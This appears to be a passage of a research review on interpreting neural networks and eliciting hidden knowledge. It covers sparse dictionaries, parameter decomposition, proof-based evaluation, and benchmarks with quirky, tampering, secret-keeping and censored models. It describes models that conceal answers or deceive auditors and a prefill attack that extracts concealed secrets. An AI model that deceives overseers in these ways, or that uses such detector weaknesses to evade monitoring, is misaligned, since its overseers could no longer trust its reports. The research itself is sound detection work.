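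Whether description length favors absorption depends on the code. In the earlier example, 30% of inputs involved an animal and 10% a dog. With a separate code for each unit, the faithful dictionary takes 1.35 bits per input and the absorbed one takes 1.19, so description length wrongly favors the absorbed dictionary, as sparsity does. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging related units in a tree and sending a child's value only when its parent is active. The faithful dictionary then takes 1.16 bits, less than the absorbed one. But a code that could exploit any relation between units would also need only 1.16 bits for the absorbed dictionary, because the on-off pattern in either dictionary determines the pattern in the other. The faithful dictionary has the shorter description under the tree code only because that code exploits parent-child relations but not mutual exclusion between units.

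Even with a fixed dictionary, one activation vector can have several descriptions with the same sparsity and error. Suppose *rain* has the direction (1, 0), *music* (0, 1) and *sport* (0.6, 0.8). The vector (2, 1) is then *rain* at 2 plus *music* at 1, or *rain* at 1.25 plus *sport* at 1.25. Both descriptions are exact and use two units, but a reader would interpret the text differently under each. The second has the lower total strength, 2.5 against 3. If *music* is active on one input in ten and *sport* on one in a hundred, it takes about 3.3 bits to state that *music* is active and 6.6 for *sport*, so the first description is shorter when strengths are recorded at a fixed precision. Description length breaks the tie by assuming that the more common unit is the right one.

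### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for a short description of the network's weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split the weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any input, and each should be as simple as possible. The paper calls the first condition faithfulness, but meeting it doesn't show that the components match the steps the network performs, since any list of numbers can be split into parts that add up to it.

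They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, and a matrix of rank *r* is a sum of *r* such pieces. With *C* components and α bits for each number recording how much a piece matters, the ideal description length for one input is

$$\sum_{\text{active } c}\big(\log_2 C + \alpha\,\mathrm{rank}(c)\big)$$

The precision α determines whether two pieces count as one component. Suppose α is 8 bits and there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits. Describing two rank-one pieces used together takes 36 bits if they are separate components and 26 if they are merged. But when an input needs only one of them, the merged component still takes 26 bits, compared with 18 for the single piece. Merging therefore shortens the description if the pieces occur together on more than 44% of the inputs that use either. If α is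 16 bits, the threshold rises to 62%.

The training loss replaces this sum with terms that gradient descent can minimise. The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The second penalises any change in the output when the network runs with only the *k* components estimated to affect it most. The third is a smooth substitute for rank.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. On the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, it found one component per feature. The components' directions were almost exactly right, but their magnitudes were about 10% too small. On a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, it found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another function. Results were less clean when the computation was spread over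 two layers. The method was also sensitive to *k*, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both obstacles. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trained a small model to predict each piece's importance *g*, from 0 to 1, on each input. During training, they multiplied each piece by a random number between *g* and 1. This number is always 1 for a piece with *g* = 1 and can be anything from 0 to 1 for a piece with *g* = 0. Training aimed to keep the output the same, while a penalty pushed every *g* towards zero. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones.

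The random multipliers rule out a kind of lookup table, in which each input has its own component. For example, a network with a single weight of 2 could be falsely decomposed into a component of 2 for the first input, another of 2 for the second, and a leftover of −2. These add up to 2, and each input needs only one component. But if half of the second component remains on the first input, the weight there becomes 3 and the output is wrong. If a component were irrelevant to an input, keeping all or part of it would not change the output.

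Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used random multipliers and also searched for the ones that damage the output most. They also penalised pieces that matter on many inputs, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text.

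The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across an eightfold range of capacity, so extra capacity did not lead to splitting. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the units they had. Individual pieces also have some causal support. Removing one piece from an attention layer sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing most others from the same matrix had little effect.

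However, the decomposition is far from exact. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A short search for damaging multipliers changed the outputs moderately, but a search 16 times as long produced outputs almost unrelated to the original's. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, because a thorough search can exploit tiny interactions that hardly ever matter. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

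They also point out that the method minimises the description length of the weights used on an input, although the aim is a short description of the computation those weights perform. The method uses rank and frequency as stand-ins for computational simplicity, which they know of no general way to measure.

### Proof length as a standard of understanding

Someone who understands a network should be able to prove facts about its behaviour without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to test interpretations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

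A proof here is a computation that yields a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy, together with an argument that the limit holds for any network of this type. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs use the interpretation to handle many inputs at once, and assume the worst case for everything the interpretation leaves unexplained.

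| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

In this framework, a wrong interpretation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. A short proof alone is little evidence of a good interpretation, since even an empty proof guarantees an accuracy of at least zero. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs used more of the interpretation, and that more faithful interpretations gave stronger guarantees for a given proof length.

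The main obstacle is noise, here meaning small parts of the computation with no evident structure. A proof must assume that these parts combine in the most harmful way. If 100 unexplained terms can each add or subtract 1, their sum could reach 100, although it would typically be about 10 if they were independent. In a large network, this assumption can make a guarantee useless even when the interpretation is nearly complete.

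The Alignment Research Center's surprise accounting avoids worst cases by giving up the guarantee. It treats unexplained quantities as independent until an explanation gives a reason not to, then adds the bits needed to state the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once one accepts it. Suppose a network outputs "true" on all 1,024 possible inputs. If "true" and "false" seem equally likely, the surprise is 1,024 bits. Listing the outputs doesn't help, because the list also takes 1,024 bits. A 20-bit explanation that makes each "true" 99% likely leaves about 15 bits of surprise, for a total of 35. A 30-bit explanation that makes every output certain leaves no surprise, so its total is 30.

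Surprise accounting again adds a penalty to a fit error, but it measures both in bits, so there is no λ to choose. The result still depends on how one writes explanations down and on what one expects before seeing them. The center has proposed it as a standard for explanations to meet, and a practical method would also have to find explanations that meet it in large networks.

### When good compressions share concepts

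Some theorists argue that efficient descriptions of the same world must share concepts, which would make ontology mismatch less serious. Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents gives conditions under which such descriptions must share concepts. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the data, such as two pages of a book, and let Λ be an unobserved variable, such as the book's language. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

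- Mediation: once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- Redundancy: *X*₁ alone determines Λ, and so does *X*₂ alone.

Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to the data but use different unobserved variables. If Λ in the first model satisfies mediation and Γ in the second satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Γ. By redundancy, Γ = *f*(*X*₁) = *g*(*X*₂) for some functions *f* and *g*. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent for any fixed value of Λ, so *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂) are too. Two quantities that are always equal and also independent must be constant, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Γ. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, and they represent the same concept. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for conditions that hold only approximately.

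Eisenstat's theory of condensation leads to a similar conclusion by considering how much information must be read to retrieve what was stored. Suppose each page has 100 bits of its own content and both reflect the same 3 bits about the language. If the language is stored in one file and the rest of each page in its own file, reading one page takes 103 bits and reading both takes 203, the least possible in each case. If both pages were in a single archive, reading just one would take all 203 bits, and if each page were stored in full in a separate file, reading both would take 206. Eisenstat shows that storage schemes that do well for every selection of variables must roughly agree on the shared content. With two variables and a perfect scheme, the shared file is a natural latent, so the proof above applies.

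These results give a reason to expect some concepts to recur in different minds and networks, but their assumptions are hard to meet in the SmartVault. A predictor that forecasts better than people do assigns different probabilities to the data, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Redundancy is also hard to achieve. If the data consist of two stretches of footage, each may determine whether the picture shows a diamond, but neither determines whether the diamond is there when a thief has faked the picture. The shared concept would then be whether the diamond looks safe. Further observations, such as weighing the pedestal, could make the diamond's presence recoverable from several sources, but only if the thief hadn't tampered with those too.

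### The choice of language and other virtues

A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. If two programming languages can each run any program, the lengths of their shortest programs for a task differ by at most a constant. That constant is the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other, and it is negligible for very long descriptions. But if the interpreter takes 10,000 bits and two explanations differ by 500, changing the language can change which explanation is shorter. For example, the human simulator can be shorter than the direct translator in a language with a short word for "what a person would conclude", but longer in a language built from the predictor's own variables.

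In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to argue that simplicity is one of several virtues of a good explanation. They distinguish three measures of it: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits given some background theory, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. For example, a dictionary with ten active units refers to fewer things than one with twenty but may take more bits to describe.

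Some of the other virtues overlap with simplicity. An explanation is hard to vary, in their definition, if no small edit increases its log accuracy minus its complexity. This quantity is the usual sum of fit error and penalty with the sign reversed, so it depends on the same choice of complexity measure. Unification, the ability to connect observations that would otherwise seem unrelated, is closer to a requirement on fit.

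Fruitfulness is the most independent of the virtues. It is how well an explanation predicts data that weren't available when it was proposed. Many of the pruned circuits for choosing a pronoun fitted the data used to find them but failed on new sentences, and measuring their size differently would not have changed that.

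## Tests on models whose knowledge is known

Nobody has a list of what a language model has learned, so researchers test interpretations on models that have learned something they don't output, but that the researchers can identify by other means. They build or find such a model and count how often a method that reads its internals recovers the hidden answer. They often run the same test on methods that use only prompts.

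A test on a model whose knowledge is known shows a penalty's effect only if researchers vary the penalty and keep the rest of the method fixed, which few do. Such a test is also an imperfect stand-in for the SmartVault problem, in which the owner worries about facts that people can't check.

### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. The mistakes included accepting a sum if its first digit was one too high, and saying that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

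They then trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where "easy" and "hard" mean the easiest and hardest quarter of each set. Harder sums involve larger numbers, and harder geography questions are about smaller towns. The training labels fit at least three properties that a probe could read:

| What the probe reads | Alice's easy questions | Bob on "5,821 + 2,134 = 8,955" |
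|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | Matches the labels | False |
| What the model will output | Matches the labels | True |
| What a person with a calculator would believe | Matches the labels | False |

The test therefore separates the truth from the model's output, but not from what a well-informed person would believe.

A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53 when scored against the truth on his hard questions. A probe trained on correct labels reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about three-quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

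| Probe | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | Alice, easy | 75% |
| Difference between average activations | Alice, easy | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice, easy | 68% |
| CCS, the consistency method | Alice, easy | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

CCS seldom picked up Bob's mistakes, but it was less accurate to begin with. It did much worse when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, although the main reason to use CCS is that it can train on unlabelled questions.

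The choice of layer mattered a great deal because probes on middle layers usually kept reporting the truth in Bob's contexts, while some probes on later layers switched to the model's output. In practice, Bob's correct answers wouldn't be available for choosing a layer, so Mallen and colleagues took the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. The probe's margin above an AUROC of 0.5 had to be at least 95% of the best probe's margin. If the best probe scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer whose probe reaches 0.88.

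This rule is a crude version of Christiano and colleagues' proposal to penalise a reporter for all the computation that produced the activations it reads. It worked here because the models represented the truth before they computed Bob's answer. The counterexample to that proposal was a predictor in which people's future beliefs become predictable before the truth does, and no quirky model has this structure.

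The experiments don't show what a penalty on the probe contributes, because logistic regression's penalty on squared weights had the same strength throughout. Restricting the fine-tuning did make a difference. Most of the models were fine-tuned only through small, low-rank adjustments to their weights. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the weights freely, the best probe's share of the gap fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Light fine-tuning may leave the original knowledge unusually intact, which would make these models easier to read than one that had learned to give false answers over a long training run.

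### Flagging unusual activations

A less ambitious aim is to detect when a model's answers can't be trusted, without recovering the right ones. Mallen and colleagues recorded their probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question deviated from that pattern. The best detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

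Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly responding to the names. Every trusted question contained "Alice", so anything without it looked unusual. They replaced the two names with 16 names of each kind and tested on names the detector hadn't seen. With one standard detector, this made the task harder on most question sets, and much harder on many of them.

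They also compared detectors based on raw activations with detectors based on the units of a TopK dictionary. On Llama 3.1 8B, the raw-activation detectors had average AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76, and the dictionary detectors had 0.73 and 0.74. One dictionary detector counted the active units that had never been active on trusted questions. Across question sets and layers, its scores correlated at 0.99 with those of a raw-activation detector, so the dictionary seems to have captured the same differences as the raw activations.

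This comparison doesn't show what sparsity contributes, because Johnston and colleagues didn't vary the number of units that could be active. They also trained the dictionaries on the model before its quirky fine-tuning, so there may have been no units for whatever the fine-tuning added. Detection on Llama was nearly perfect for arithmetic but often close to chance elsewhere. The model hadn't properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on some question sets, but it had on sentiment, where most detectors still did badly.

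### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets closer to the SmartVault. In one of them, each example is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the hardest object in the vault, the shiniest object, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and earlier code has overwritten the other two checks, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

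The training data have a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones. The task is then to tell real positives from fake ones without labels for either from the untrusted part.

Training a probe on the trusted part is ambiguous in the same way as the SmartVault example, because "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" fit the trusted data equally well. One technique removes the second possibility by comparing untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive with the other untrusted examples. It finds the direction between the two groups' average activations, erases that direction from the activations, and then trains the probe on trusted examples. The erasure works like an infinite penalty on using that direction.

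Another technique uses failed tampering. If one measurement is positive and the others are negative, something has probably tampered with the positive one. Researchers can train a probe to detect these inconsistent cases, then apply it to examples where all the measurements agree. This works only if failed tampering resembles successful tampering inside the model.

A second dataset contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system that has to make a profit but sometimes deceives its auditors instead. Ordinary probes trained on the trusted stories did significantly worse than chance, ranking fake positives above real ones. The version with the erased direction beat the simple baselines, which is some evidence that this kind of restriction helps. The probe for failed tampering did better still, but much worse than a probe trained on the correct answers.

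Results on the other datasets were mixed. Four techniques beat the baselines on the vault programs, though the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to the probe trained on correct answers. On a dataset about whether code is correct, no technique did much better than the baselines. The model for that dataset was poor at predicting even the measurements, so it may not have encoded enough information for any probe to find. Roger and colleagues could score the techniques because they had the correct answers, either from running the programs or from asking GPT-4 directly.

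### Dictionaries against ordinary probes

If a dictionary has a unit for the concept someone is looking for, a probe that reads only a few units should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. The advantage should be greatest when the data are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with public dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B.

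For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 dictionary units whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on those units with an L1 penalty. The competing probes used raw activations. To avoid crediting dictionaries with wins due to chance, they used validation data to choose the best of all available methods, then measured whether adding dictionary probes to those methods improved the result on test data.

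With plenty of balanced data, the validation step chose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance also did not meaningfully improve when the training set had as few as two examples, or when one class was as rare as 5%. When up to half of the training labels were flipped at random, the validation labels were no longer reliable, so a dictionary probe was compared directly with logistic regression on raw activations, and it did no better.

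Dictionary probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single unit had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The description "mentions of living rooms" fitted the unit well on the English sentences that people would normally use to check it.

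Unlike most of these studies, the one by Kantamneni and colleagues varied sparsity itself. Among dictionaries of the same width, those with more active units gave better probes. This fits the earlier evidence that many public dictionaries are too sparse and mix features as a result. But a less sparse dictionary also preserves more information about the activations, which would help a probe whether or not the units were correct. The study also compared eight kinds of dictionary, from the original L1 design to the nested one. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

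One of their cases does suggest that a strong restriction can help. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the output of a unit that seemed to detect bad grammar often differed from the labels, and the labels often looked wrong. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgement differed from about 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single unit was more accurate than a probe with 128 units, which was considerably more accurate than a probe on raw activations.

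Probes that were less able to fit the labels copied fewer of the labels' mistakes. A penalty that favours the direct translator over the human simulator should have this effect. But all three probes had about the same accuracy over the whole test set. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, equal overall accuracy means that a probe that does 12 points better on the mislabelled sentences does about 4 points worse on the others. Logistic regression on raw activations could also find many of the mislabelled sentences.

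Other researchers had reported better results for dictionaries, and Kantamneni and colleagues attribute some of the difference to weak baselines. On 19.6% of tasks, a dictionary probe that used each unit's highest strength anywhere in the text beat an ordinary probe that read only the last word. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probe a learned way to combine information from the whole text. They also mention a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which modified dictionary probes did better on safety-related tasks, though again only against probes that read a single position.

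People already knew the labels for these tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give only a small advantage in ordinary probing. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the usefulness of current dictionaries than against the claim that some units match features of the network.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Planting a secret in a model gives a more direct test, because the model's answers are supposed to conceal it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it, and could find the word both with prompts and by reading the model's internals.

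Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and harder comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, using three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third gives advice suited to a man or a woman. Each denies having the information when asked. A smaller language model, the auditor, receives one technique's output and has to guess the secret.

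The best techniques didn't read the model's internals. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. On direct questions, prefill attacks revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They were much less effective at revealing the secret word, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that word.

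Two other techniques read a middle layer. The logit lens converts activations into the words that the model would predict if the layer were its last. The dictionary technique gives the auditor the most informative active units, which it finds by scoring each unit as

$$\text{average strength}\times\log\frac{1}{\text{share of text on which the unit is active}}$$

This score favours rare units. A unit active on one word in a thousand scores three times as high as an equally strong unit active on one word in ten. Both techniques generally helped the auditor, but less than prefill attacks did. They worked best on ordinary requests, where the model has to use its secret to answer. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations.

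Descriptions of dictionary units helped the auditor less than lists of words did. This result partly reflects the descriptions rather than the units themselves, because these secrets resemble single words, while the descriptions are broader and vary in quality. The study didn't compare dictionaries of different sparsity.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples about one topic can leave traces of that topic in a model's activations on any text, which would make a secret too easy to read. Cywiński and colleagues therefore mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations when training the models for the secret word and the user's gender. An earlier draft omitted this step, and its methods for reading internals worked unrealistically well on the secret word.

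### Censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses two Chinese Qwen3 models with no deliberately planted knowledge. The models often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or give false answers. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they contain more knowledge than their answers usually show. The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts taken from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini.

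Across ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen model's answers included 26% of the facts. After the model was fine-tuned on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, its answers included 73%. These examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have encoded them. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also made its answers more truthful, which suggests part of the improvement came from weakening the censorship rather than encouraging honesty.

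The methods that read internals did less well. Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that a sparse dictionary recovered the facts effectively. A few units seemed to add something, but most were closely tied to the words that activated them. The researchers had kept keywords about Chinese topics out of the units' descriptions so that the dictionary couldn't succeed merely by retrieving related texts.

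Probes were more useful for detecting false answers. They were trained on pairs in which the model makes the same statement after being told to be accurate and after being told to be inaccurate. A probe trained this way also worked on censored answers, although none of the pairs concerned censorship. On the smaller model, it was nearly as good as asking the censored model whether the answer was accurate. On the larger model, asking worked better and came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini. The probes used a fixed penalty, so these results compare probing with prompting rather than one penalty with another.

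The hidden knowledge here is real, but people have it too, so a reporter that answered with what a well-informed historian believes would do well on every question.

### Readers that answer in words

Probes require people to choose a property, and dictionaries require them to interpret units. Activation oracles, like the one Karvonen and colleagues built, answer in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) classes them, along with the earlier method LatentQA, as decoders outside the model. It instead trains a second persona within the model to report what the first one leaves out. The paper argues that a model has direct access to its own internal states, and cites earlier work that found models were better at explaining their own computations than those of other models.

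Little besides their training examples restricts these maps. A linear probe can't express most false interpretations, but an oracle is a whole language model, so it already contains detailed knowledge of what people believe. It can also confabulate, that is, give a plausible answer that doesn't come from the activations.

Cywiński and colleagues used a control that would suit such readers. They extracted the same kind of information from the original model, which had never learned the secret, and gave it to the auditor. This information didn't help and sometimes made the guesses worse, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. If an oracle named the secret word as often from the original model's activations as from the fine-tuned model's, its answers would be guesses.

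A sparse bottleneck would restrict the reader further by giving it only a short list of active concepts instead of the full activations. This limits how much information about the input reaches the reader, but the part that compiles the list still receives the full activations. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample to compressed summaries, that part simulates a person and passes on the simulated person's answers. The control with the original model wouldn't detect this, because a human simulator also gets its information from the activations, and its answers change whenever the footage does.
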